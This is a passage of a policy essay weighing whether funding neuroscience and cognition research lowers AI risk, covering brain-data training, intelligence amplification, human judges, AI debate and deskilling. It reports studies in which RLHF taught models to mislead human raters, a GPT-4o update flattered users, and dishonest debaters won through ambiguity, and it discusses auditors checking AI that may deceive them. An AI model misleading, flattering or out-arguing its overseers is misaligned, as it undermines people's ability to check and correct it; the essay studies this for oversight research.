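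The notes to an earlier podcast with Sussillo, *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, mention Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which use more computing power tend to beat those that rely on researchers' own ideas about thinking. They also suggest that studying the brain may be the only way past AI's current limitations. If the bitter lesson continues to hold, a company will gain more from another data centre than from a brain atlas, and public neuroscience will add little to the risk. If progress stalls, neuroscience could matter much more to AI. But a long stall would also give slow research on the mind time to help people, so the research is most likely to do harm under the same conditions in which it is most likely to do good.

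Some neuroscientists present faster AI as a reason to fund them. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) argued that society must invest in basic research combining neuroscience and AI to accelerate AI. Its 27 authors include Sussillo, LeCun and Bengio. A commenter in *The relative importance of existing insights extracted from neuroscience*, a forum discussion of the paper, expected more such appeals because the AI industry is so large. That is a reason to discount the promises of faster AI somewhat, but a minister who wants brain research to reduce the risk from AI should not fund a programme whose stated purpose is to speed AI up.

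### Collecting data on what AI lacks

In *Cognitive Dark Matter* (March 2026, revised August), Mineault, Griffiths and Escola propose a programme to collect data on mental abilities that AI lacks, then use the data both to train AI and to understand people.

The researchers start from the fact that AI can do some very hard tasks but fail at easier ones. They asked three leading models from late 2025 to write a web page with three chess puzzles, each winnable in one move. The models wrote good code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with invalid positions. In a separate session, the researchers repeatedly gave feedback to Anthropic's coding tool, but it persisted with a failing approach instead of checking the positions with a chess library it had already loaded. Newer models may not make this mistake, as the researchers expected.

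Mineault and colleagues blame the training data, because AI companies train models mostly on what people write and do, which leaves out most of the thinking behind it. They use the term "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. These include metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), switching strategy when the rules change, learning throughout life, inventing new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

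They would collect three kinds of data on these abilities:

- estimates of hidden mental steps, which researchers get by fitting models of human thinking to large behavioural experiments;
- records of people at work on a problem, such as their eye movements or what they say when asked to think aloud;
- brain recordings that researchers make while people do a task.

Developers could then train an AI system to match the process as well as the answer. In small experiments, other researchers have improved audio and video models on some tasks by training them on brain activity. But the existing large brain-imaging data sets mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. AI companies also rarely test for the missing abilities. Mineault and colleagues looked at 37 benchmarks that three companies used to evaluate their late-2025 models and found only two that clearly tested for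 them.

Mineault and colleagues also compare how quickly success rates fall for AI models and people as tasks get longer. If a system completes 80% of one-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail in every minute, it will complete half of the tasks that take about three hours. With the same score on one-hour tasks, leading models since GPT-4 would complete half of the five-hour tasks, and people would complete half of the 25-hour tasks. The researchers think people's success rate falls more slowly partly because people notice and correct their own mistakes.

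The human figure is uncertain, because the curve behind it implies that people would fail a fifth of tasks lasting only about four minutes. It may partly reflect differences in skill among the people tested. Developers have made rapid progress without closing this gap. The tasks that the best models complete half the time have grown from four minutes long with GPT-4 to about 16 hours with Anthropic's Mythos. Brain data may therefore be unnecessary, or it may remove a weakness that the usual methods do not.

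Mineault and colleagues argue that the programme would make AI safer, because people could more easily understand and predict its failures. That is plausible for metacognition, since a model that knows when it is likely to be wrong can stop and ask. But the same model could work alone for longer. Social reasoning could help a chatbot comfort a distressed user or manipulate her. Lifelong learning is the most worrying item on the list. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so adding that ability would move AI directly towards AGI as they define it.

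The researchers say the data would help us understand human thinking even if AI companies solved these problems without it. That is a good reason for a science agency to fund the work, but it doesn't show that the work would lower the risk from AI. A government should count at least part of the cost as spending on AI capabilities.

### Where would the cleverer people go?

Benson-Tilsen wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to look for arguments that could convince him amplification is a mistake. He doesn't believe all the arguments he lists, but some give him real pause. He assumes the technology would be open to everyone, since restricting it to people of good character seems impractical and wrong.

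He distinguishes large AI training runs, which need data centres, from theoretical AI research, which people can do on ordinary computers. Amplification would directly speed up theory the most, because its main bottleneck is difficult ideas. Companies that run large training projects would benefit through recruitment, since they could target enhanced people with offers of money and status. He notes that people still join these companies despite many public warnings. Regulators would benefit less, because explaining a danger to voters and negotiating a law depend more on time and patience than on brilliant ideas. If researchers sped up and regulators didn't, the rules might stop working, as rules against tax evasion and film piracy often do.

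This is a serious problem for his plan, which relies on a ban on AGI research to give amplification time to work. Governments can enforce a ban most easily by watching data centres, but amplification would give the biggest direct boost to the research they can't see. If an enhanced theorist found a way to build AGI on a few ordinary computers, the ban could fail just as the first enhanced generation grew up.

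He also lists reasons extra brainpower might help AI capabilities more than alignment, the reverse of what Bostrom expected. Capabilities researchers can try many ideas at once and quickly see what works. Alignment researchers have to understand why earlier ideas failed before they know where to look, so they can't divide the work as easily. Alignment may also depend more on patience and humility, which have less to do with IQ.

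Benson-Tilsen adds that alignment gains most from extremely clever people, while capabilities research also gains from those who are only somewhat clever. Small improvements could still help alignment, because a rise in the average increases the number of extremely clever people by a larger percentage than the number of somewhat clever people. If a generation's average IQ rose by 3 points and the spread stayed the same, the share above 130 would rise by 58% and the share above 145 by 89%.

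Enhanced people's values might also drift away from everyone else's. Parents who ignore a strong taboo to enhance their children may be reckless in other ways and pass that on. Children who grow up facing hostility may care less about the society that rejected them. If the first large group of enhanced people formed a close community, they could share the same mistakes, and AI companies could try to recruit them together. Other people might then trust them too much and let them build AGI. These fears are more speculative than the fear about recruitment, since AI companies already recruit gifted people.

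A reader of the essay pointed out that almost none of the people with an IQ above 145 work on AI risk. The reader first estimated that there were about 11 million such people, but later lowered the figure. Perhaps being clever does little to help people see which problems matter most. Benson-Tilsen tentatively replied that this kind of judgement also needs other traits, but that people who have those traits achieve more if they are also clever. That may be true, but then raising IQ alone would be a wasteful way to get more people with both.

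### Do his replies work?

In the first essay, published as tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen argued that wide access would protect society. Most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, so making everyone more able would make the majority better at restraining the few who try. This is his best answer to the fear of capture by a small group. But with genetic methods this protection would come slowly, because they wouldn't enhance adults who are already alive. Even if every child born from 2040 were enhanced, most voters in 2070 would still be unenhanced.

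On recruitment, he replies that society may need more brainpower to stop steering its geniuses into AI. This reply is hard to test because it could be used against almost any objection to amplification. It also works only if the extra brainpower solves the problem before making it worse. He doubts the sincerity of some critics because few of them are trying to fix the society they describe, but their sincerity doesn't affect whether they are right.

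He hopes that cleverer AI developers would see the danger because he expects greater understanding to make it feel concrete, as knowing about viruses makes people afraid of a used needle. People can easily deceive themselves about a danger that seems abstract and distant. Greater understanding could have this effect on the most intelligent people. But at least within the ordinary range, intelligence does little to stop people from favouring what they already believe, and a developer with a large salary has a strong incentive to believe that the work is safe.

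The sign of *c* is therefore uncertain for amplification. This doesn't show that amplification would raise the risk overall, but advocates shouldn't assume that a larger gain in IQ means a larger gain in safety.

### Conditions on grants

Research that aims to understand the mind is the most likely to give AI developers useful knowledge, though the risk varies a lot between projects. Recordings of people solving problems are much closer to training data than an atlas of cell types is. Amplifying human abilities is the most likely to supply AI companies with more capable staff. Genetic methods would teach developers little, because a list of gene variants doesn't explain how a brain thinks, but implants could produce brain recordings as well as more capable people. Protecting existing abilities, with reliance drills or cleaner pipes, is the least likely to speed up AI in either way.

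For brain data, the most useful condition would be to pay in stages. Mineault and colleagues suggest collecting about 500 hours of well-labelled data before deciding whether to collect far more. They chose that amount because neuroscientists have widely reused data sets of about that size, and they want to find out whether the approach works at all. A government could add a safety test:

1. Researchers train two copies of a small model, one with the brain data and the other with the same amount of ordinary data.
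2. They compare how well each copy predicts its own mistakes, and how well each does on tests of general ability.
3. The government pays for more data only if the brain data improves the first result much more than the second.

The government would have to set the passing scores beforehand, because researchers who want more money can find something encouraging in almost any result. A small model might respond differently from a large one, so passing the test would justify only the next stage.

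Funders could also keep brain recordings in a controlled archive, as NIH does with much human genetic data, and give access only to researchers who agree not to train general-purpose AI on them. Privacy is another good reason to do this. But the agreement wouldn't cover ideas in published papers, and a rich company could make its own recordings. Restrictions would also slow scientists who want to use the data to treat disease. The restrictions seem worthwhile for large sets of recordings of complex thinking but excessive for most other neuroscience data.

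Grant conditions are much less effective for amplification, because they apply to the laboratory and not to the children who result from its work. A government could make capture by a few less likely by requiring wide access and refusing to fund laboratories that AI companies own. But it couldn't stop an enhanced child from growing up and joining an AI company.

Public money could, however, make safety work more attractive to clever people who are already alive. Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might produce the technology for strong amplification of human intelligence within 5 to 10 years, after which the children would have to grow up. At $200,000 a year each, $200 million would pay 100 very able people to work on AI safety for a decade, and they could start next year.

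## Which research on human thinking bears directly on AI safety?

If a government paid very able people to work on AI safety, some could be psychologists. AI developers rely on human judgement to train and check their systems, so research on how people judge an AI system's work belongs to both human cognition research and AI safety. For such a project, *c* and *s* are equal, and funding it takes nothing from either field. But these projects are a small part of research on the mind, and some of the best-known studies of how AI affects people's thinking are only loosely connected to safety.

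### When people's mistakes train AI

Developers can't write down everything that people value. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe a way around this:

1. People answer many questions about which of two actions or answers is better.
2. Researchers train a model to predict those choices.
3. They train the AI system to do what the model predicts people would prefer.

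An AI system trained on people's answers can go wrong because of errors in those answers as well as errors from the machine learning. People have biases, lack the specialist knowledge some questions require, and can't work through very large problems. The system may have no standard of truth apart from what people approve of, so it can learn to give plausible wrong answers without any intention to deceive.

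Asking more people helps only if they tend to be right. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if the question misleads people and each has only a 40% chance. A developer who collected more answers to the misleading question would train the wrong behaviour more reliably.

For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people to judge, in a few minutes, answers that a model gave before and after the usual training on human preferences. The training made the model more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming tasks. A similar problem appeared outside the laboratory in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days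 because it flattered users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought might have weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

### Can people judge a debate between machines?

Irving and Askell want AI to learn the answers people would give if they knew everything relevant, had unlimited time and had noticed their own biases. Nobody can interview such people, so researchers need methods that help ordinary people get closer to those answers. Irving and Askell concentrate on a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

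Suppose someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday, and one recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person judging the debate didn't need to know either fact beforehand. The hope is that an honest debater can always expose a lie, so that telling the truth is the best way to win.

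Whether debate leads to better answers depends on the judge. A judge who changes her mind when someone points out a bias could reach answers she would never have found alone, but one who enjoys hearing his prejudices confirmed would reward the system that confirmed them. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves people's judgement above some threshold of ability and worsens it below, and they don't know which side people are on. They hope researchers can find or train "superjudges", as psychologists did with superforecasters.

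In 2019 AI systems couldn't yet hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as the two debaters and the judge. In their prototype, both debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw, plus one pixel that each debater may reveal at the end. In informal games, the honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. But the game would no longer be a good model of AI debate if the judge gave each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed and an AI system might not.

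Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge chose the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding. In a second debate, letting the judge ask questions throughout fixed this problem. OpenAI, where Irving and Askell were starting this research, advertised for social scientists to take it further.

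### What happened when researchers tried it

In early work on debate in 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They proposed a form of cross-examination that questions a copy of the debater saved earlier in the argument, before it knew which meaning would be convenient. Researchers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person, so experiments with people can only approximate the method. Dishonest debaters could also win with long arguments whose flaws were too hard to find. A newer version of debate might avoid that problem under some conditions, but UK AISI says nobody has tested it with people.

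Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short, one-round debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Later experiments gave more encouraging results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters argue over several rounds about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

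Prejudice seems to reduce the benefit of debate without removing it. When Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate claims about COVID-19, people judged the claims about 10% more accurately than with a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs and 5% for sceptics.

These results bear directly on oversight because the participants did the job a human overseer would do. But the researchers could check the judges' answers against known correct ones, and nobody has a known correct answer to whether a new kind of AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think debate may fail on such questions because it has no good way of combining pieces of evidence that share an error.

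AI debaters are also improving much faster than human judges. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at UK AISI and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Irving and Askell's plan to learn about AI debates by watching people debate now looks less reliable, because a judge who can spot a human champion's misleading arguments may not spot an AI's.

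Hackenburg's participants weren't overseeing an AI system, so the study only suggests a danger to oversight. Giving to a charity is different from approving a power grid's control software, and a safety inspector would have colleagues, records and time. In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), almost 77,000 people discussed politics with 19 AI models. That experiment is more worrying on one point, because the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. However, each model argued without the opponent it would face in a debate. The most important experiments now would put the most persuasive systems on both sides of a debate and measure whether people can still find the truth.

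### What the Alignment Project pays for

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, an AISI paper, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, update the 2019 argument. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement that changes with context, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. They think the cognitive and social sciences have a major part to play in solving them. Cognitive scientists have begun to take an interest too, and *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) appeared in the proceedings of their main society's annual meeting.

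UK AISI's Alignment Project can pay for this work. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million and offered up to £1 million to researchers in fields "from computer sciences to cognitive science", in the UK government's words. It received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and by then had £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

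UK AISI lists cognitive science among the winners' fields, but its announcement doesn't divide the money by field. The three projects it describes are an AI system designed to be safe, an economic study of rules and incentives, and a more predictable way of training models. A fourth project, *(Mis)aligned Preferences*, is closer to Irving and Askell's concerns. Led by John Duchi, a statistician and engineer at Stanford, it will study what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. If cognitive science received a tenth of the fund, it would get £2.7 million, about 4% of the £69 million that ARIA is spending on devices that interface with the brain.

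The agenda has three main topics. The first is how to get reliable training data from unreliable people, for example by letting them discuss their choices, giving them more time, or counting confident answers more heavily. The second is using human participants to test methods such as debate. The third is auditing, where people check the actions of AI systems that may be trying to deceive them.

Old psychology research can help with auditing AI. Software would flag suspicious actions for a person to review, and almost all of them might be harmless. UK AISI worries that people can't keep paying attention under those conditions, and psychologists have measured how badly they do. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one,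 but 30% when only 1% did. An AI company could therefore test its auditors on mostly harmless actions, and might plant extra fake attacks to keep them alert, as airports do with images of weapons.

Although a government can't redirect companies' research budgets, Microsoft agreed to contribute to the fund, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million (£5.6 million). In February the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of the programme that summer. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

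The United States pays for some of this research through ordinary science funding. In November 2025, NSF gave $900,000 over four years to a computer science professor and a cognitive science professor at the University of California, Irvine, to study how people and AI make decisions together, according to UC Irvine's *Improving human-AI decision-making* (2025). NSF's cuts to research on human thinking could end grants like this one.

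Training on human feedback makes chatbots more pleasant and useful as well as safer, so companies have a good reason to pay for better feedback themselves. Public money probably does more good on problems that companies have little commercial reason to study, such as how well people spot dangerous actions when only one action in ten thousand is dangerous.

### Borrowing safety from the brain

Another group of researchers, including Patrick Mineault and Niccolò Zanichelli, wants to study the brain to make AI itself safer. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), they note that people are the only generally intelligent agents we know. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. If these abilities come from how the brain is built and how it learns, engineers might be able to copy them. The roadmap covers seven ways to do so.

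| Proposal | What researchers would do | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the senses | Train vision systems to respond to images as animal brains do | Small changes to an image would fool them less often |
| Model brain and body together | Simulate an animal that acts in a virtual world | AI might learn to explore as cautiously as animals do |
| Simulate the brain in detail | Build models from maps of neurons and their connections | AI might share more of our limits and motives |
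| Build cognitive architectures | Give AI explicit parts for tasks such as reasoning about other people's beliefs | People could inspect it more easily, and it might follow the intention behind an instruction |
| Train on brain recordings | Add brain data to an existing model's training | Its reasoning might become more like a person's |
| Infer the brain's goals | Work out which internal rewards make people careful or kind | Developers would have better goals to train for |
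| Apply neuroscientists' methods to AI | Analyse artificial networks with tools made for real ones | Researchers could see more of what a model is doing |

The first proposal has some experimental support. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues showed images to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in their visual cortex. They then trained an image-recognition network with a penalty for representing two pictures as more or less similar than the mouse brains did. The network recognised ordinary images as well as before, did much better on noisy ones, and was harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures. Since the roadmap appeared, Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) have trained a model on recordings from mouse visual cortex that can predict how the neurons will respond to new kinds of images. Such a model would let researchers run far more experiments than they could on living mice.

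Better computer vision would help self-driving cars more than it would help anyone control an AI system that deceives its makers. Inferring the brain's goals is much closer to the main problem of alignment, but much harder. Even a perfect account of human motives would include cruelty and ambition, so someone would still have to decide which motives an AI should copy.

Analysing AI with neuroscientists' methods is the most practical idea. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program trained to represent natural images with only a few active units at a time develops edge detectors like those in the brain. AI researchers now use the same principle to separate the concepts mixed together inside a language model. This work needs no new brain recordings, so a funder who wants more of it should support interpretability research, which is already part of AI safety.

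The roadmap's most direct sequel is the programme that Mineault and two others proposed in 2026 to collect data on mental abilities that AI lacks. There are doubts about whether this programme and the other proposals that require large new data sets would speed up AI. These proposals are a weaker example of overlap between the two fields than research on human judges, which helps people check AI systems however those systems are built.

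### Does AI weaken the people who check it?

Overseers may get worse at their job because they use AI. The most careful study of learning is Hamsa Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with their usual books, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor that teachers had helped set up to give hints instead of answers. The chatbot raised pupils' marks during practice by 48%, and the tutor by 127%. In the exam that followed, which pupils took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had used only books, and the tutor group scored about the same as the book group.

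The harm came from how the chatbot was set up, which a school can change. Nobody in the study had to check an AI system's work, so it provides no direct evidence about oversight. But it suggests that trainees who let AI solve their problems may not learn enough to notice its mistakes later.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, bears more directly on oversight. Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools and gave half the programmers an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they review code written by AI. But the experiment was small and lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

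*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) got far more attention than its evidence deserves. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or unaided, while caps recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain areas. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups. In a final session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and their brain connections were still weaker than those of people who were used to working unaided.

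Only 18 people took part in that last session, and nine of them switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided. Milos Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, and inconsistencies in how Kosmyna's team reported the results. The people who had worked unaided had also practised doing so three times. Lower brain activity while a machine does the work isn't evidence of damage. At most, the study suggests that people remember little of what they let a chatbot write, which could matter if an official signs a safety report that AI has drafted.

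The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of doctors who were already experts. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. That is a fall of six percentage points, or roughly a fifth of the original rate.

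This is fairly close to oversight, since a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided is less likely to notice one the AI has missed. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so other changes could explain the result. The centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired doctors may find less. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the earlier unaided rate, which suggests the patients or working conditions had changed.

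Some newer experiments test ways to prevent the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) assigned 704 people to five conditions, including one without AI, one with AI alone, and one with AI plus feedback on their own thinking. The feedback led people to leave less of the work to the AI, but it didn't make them significantly better at judging their own ability. On a six-question test, people scored higher than they had predicted by 0.93 points without AI, 0.53 with AI alone, and 0.60 with AI plus feedback. Differences that small between the groups could easily be due to chance. An organisation might therefore get its staff to do more of their own thinking and still have to test them to find out who can work without AI.

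People's sense of their own accuracy also matters for training AI. A rater who is right 90% of the time should outweigh five who are each independently right 60% of the time, but developers who rely on stated confidence need raters to know how accurate they are. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people estimated the probability that an image belonged to a certain category, first with the correct answers as feedback, then with predictions from AI, and finally with neither. Some saw an AI system's original probabilities, which were too cautious, while others saw corrected probabilities or a plain category. The overly cautious probabilities improved people's calibration, meaning how well their stated probabilities matched how often they were right. The AI's caution may have offset their overconfidence, so the most accurate AI adviser may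 not be the best one for training overseers.

An overseer also has to know when to believe an AI system that sounds sure of itself. *Learning to Trust* (2026) has a good design for studying this. Participants see only how confident a system is and have to predict whether its answer is correct. The system is right exactly half the time, so nobody can do well by always trusting it. In one condition, it is right more often when it is less confident, and people have to learn to adjust their trust accordingly. A company could train auditors in the same way on records of its own models' past mistakes.

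Better design can also help people judge AI output. Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the evidence it had found. A company could make this inexpensive change without waiting for people's reasoning to improve.

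Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, extends the worry from individuals to governments. He argues that AI produces more information and more difficult decisions than institutions can handle, that overloaded institutions regulate AI badly, and that badly regulated AI overloads them further. He presents no new data, and a government's overload would be hard to measure. But his remedies include making developers document their systems and submit to independent audits, which would leave regulators less to work out. A government could require both by law, and the officials who enforced it would need the same training as any other overseer.

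## What evidence would show that the shift changes the risk from AI?

Nobody can measure existential risk by waiting to see what happens. If better-trained officials cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, the world would most likely survive with or without the training, and nobody could tell afterwards what it had achieved. But human cognition research can make AI safer in the way its advocates hope only if four things are true, and researchers can look for evidence of each:

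1. Money produces research that nobody would otherwise have done.
2. The research raises or protects people's abilities.
3. More able people make better decisions about AI.
4. Better decisions make a catastrophe less likely.

Because all four have to hold, a rise in test scores is weak evidence about risk. Researchers would also have to measure any harm from speeding up AI, and subtract it.

### From money to research

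Governments tend to fund fields that already look promising. If a field gets more money and then makes more discoveries, it might have made them anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got around this problem by using a quirk in how NIH awards grants:

1. A committee of scientists who specialise in a topic, such as cell signalling, scores and ranks the applications on it.
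2. The institute responsible for a disease, such as cancer, collects the applications relevant to it from many committees.
3. The institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out.

An application just above the cut-off for a grant is hardly better than one just below it. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. If luck decided which of them won, about half of those on any topic should have succeeded. Suppose ten of these applications are on cell signalling in cancer, and seven win grants instead of the expected five. At the average grant of $1.6 million, the topic gets an extra $3.2 million that has little to do with its promise.

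They then traced the grants to the papers that acknowledged them, and the papers to the company patents that cited them. Companies might have cut their own research in response to public funding, so the researchers also counted patents that cited similar papers. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The margin of error runs from about zero to five, but a simpler comparison that didn't use the windfalls gave a more precise estimate of 3.6. The same $10 million produced only 0.08 patents on drugs that had reached late clinical trials or the market, or one for every $125 million.

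At least half of the extra patents were for a different disease from the one the institute had paid to study. A minister who funds memory research to help people oversee AI should expect many of the results to be used in other fields, possibly in AI itself.

A later analysis of the same agency suggests that even its lower-ranked grants matter. *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes how Clancy and three economists from the patent study identified the grants that a 40% smaller budget would have excluded between 1980 and 2007. More than half of the new drugs they examined had patents citing at least one paper from those grants. But a company can cite a paper it didn't need, and only 14 drugs had patents that directly acknowledged support from the grants.

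Research on the mind may work differently from drug research. Fifteen years after NIH awarded the grants, patents had cited work from over 60% of those for infectious disease but only 20% of those for mental health. Azoulay and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean mental health research is less effective, because findings in some fields are harder to patent. In education research, *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) reports that scholars published more after winning NSF grants, but their papers did no better on measures based on citations or journals.

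These studies are only distantly related to AI policy. Nobody needs a patent to use a better method of checking an AI system's answers, and a paper can go uncited because nobody found it useful. The missing test would apply the windfall method to the NIH institutes for mental health, neurology and ageing, and count two other outcomes: methods for training or protecting mental abilities that still worked when independent researchers tried them, and papers and patents from AI companies that cite the research, as a rough measure of how much it speeds up AI.

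### From research to ability

The IQ gains from schooling are the best evidence that a government can raise ability. But governments built schools long before IQ tests existed, so these gains don't show that research on the mind raises ability.

A funder could choose 100 projects that promise to raise or protect some mental ability, and have each team write down in advance what it expects to achieve. An independent team would then test every resulting method. If the projects cost $1 million each and five produced a method that worked, each working method would have cost $20 million. The funder could compare that with the cost of a similar gain from an existing option, such as another year of school.

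Genetic methods are too slow for such a trial, but geneticists can already check how well a polygenic score predicts differences between adult siblings. That would show whether embryo selection could produce modest gains, but not whether it could produce the large gains that strong amplification requires.

### From ability to decisions

The best evidence that training improves judgement comes from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. IARPA was new at the time and wanted to prevent errors like the services' false conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament ran from 2011 to 2015, and five teams and a control group estimated probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events.

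The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also ran an experiment on its own volunteers. It randomly assigned some of them to a course of no more than an hour, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average independent evidence and to watch for common biases. The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a question with a yes or no answer:

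score = 2 × (1 − probability given to the correct answer)²

A forecaster who assigns the correct answer a 70% probability scores 0.18, and one who assigns it 50% scores 0.5. The trained volunteers did better in all four years.

| Tournament year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
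| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The gains are modest. For someone with a score of 0.40, a 10% improvement means giving the correct answer a 58% probability instead of 55%. But few interventions do as much in an hour, and the trained group kept its advantage through each nine-month season. Volunteers who scored higher on cognitive tests were also more accurate, though training explained more of the differences in accuracy than test scores did. The volunteers were unusually well educated, which may have made ability look less important than it is. The project also counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. If the course led some weaker forecasters to drop out, the trained group would look better than it should.

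Most of the questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and IARPA chose ones whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. An AI catastrophe has never happened, may be decades away, and may have a very low probability in any given year. The Brier score is almost useless for such events. If no catastrophe happens this year, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0002, and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000002. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but it would take centuries of scores to show who was right. An accurate forecaster may also make bad decisions, or advise a minister who ignores her.

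Other evidence concerns cooperation, which matters because slowing AI would require rivals to trust each other. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports experiments with 792 university students. In the main experiment, the researchers split students into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups based on an intelligence test, without telling them why, and had them play a game in pairs. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

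A player who cheats gains two points now but can lose many more later. If their partner cooperates until someone cheats, the player can expect 192 points from cooperating throughout. Cheating at once would bring 50 points in the first round and about 75 in the rest, for a total of about 125.

Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the rate rose to 80–90% in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring group. Much of the difference came from students in the lower-scoring group who cheated just after both players had cooperated. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the two groups behaved alike once they had reached an agreement. Intelligence therefore seems to have helped people stick to a profitable plan rather than made them kinder.

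Two further results weaken this argument for enhancing everyone. When Proto and colleagues mixed students of all scores, the groups cooperated about as much as the higher-scoring ones, so a few able people may be enough to teach the rest. And when the chance of another round fell to 50%, both the higher- and lower-scoring groups mostly stopped cooperating. A government that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others may see the AI race as a game with very few rounds left, and then cleverer negotiators might not help much.

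The students also didn't know how intelligent their partners were. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence in a later experiment (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*), cooperation fell. The more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. Enhanced diplomats would probably face this problem, because their governments and everyone else would know who they were. Real negotiators also have to guess what their rivals are doing, while the students saw every move. A closer test would use officials as players, hide some of their moves, and let one side win the whole game by cheating at the right moment.

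### From decisions to risk

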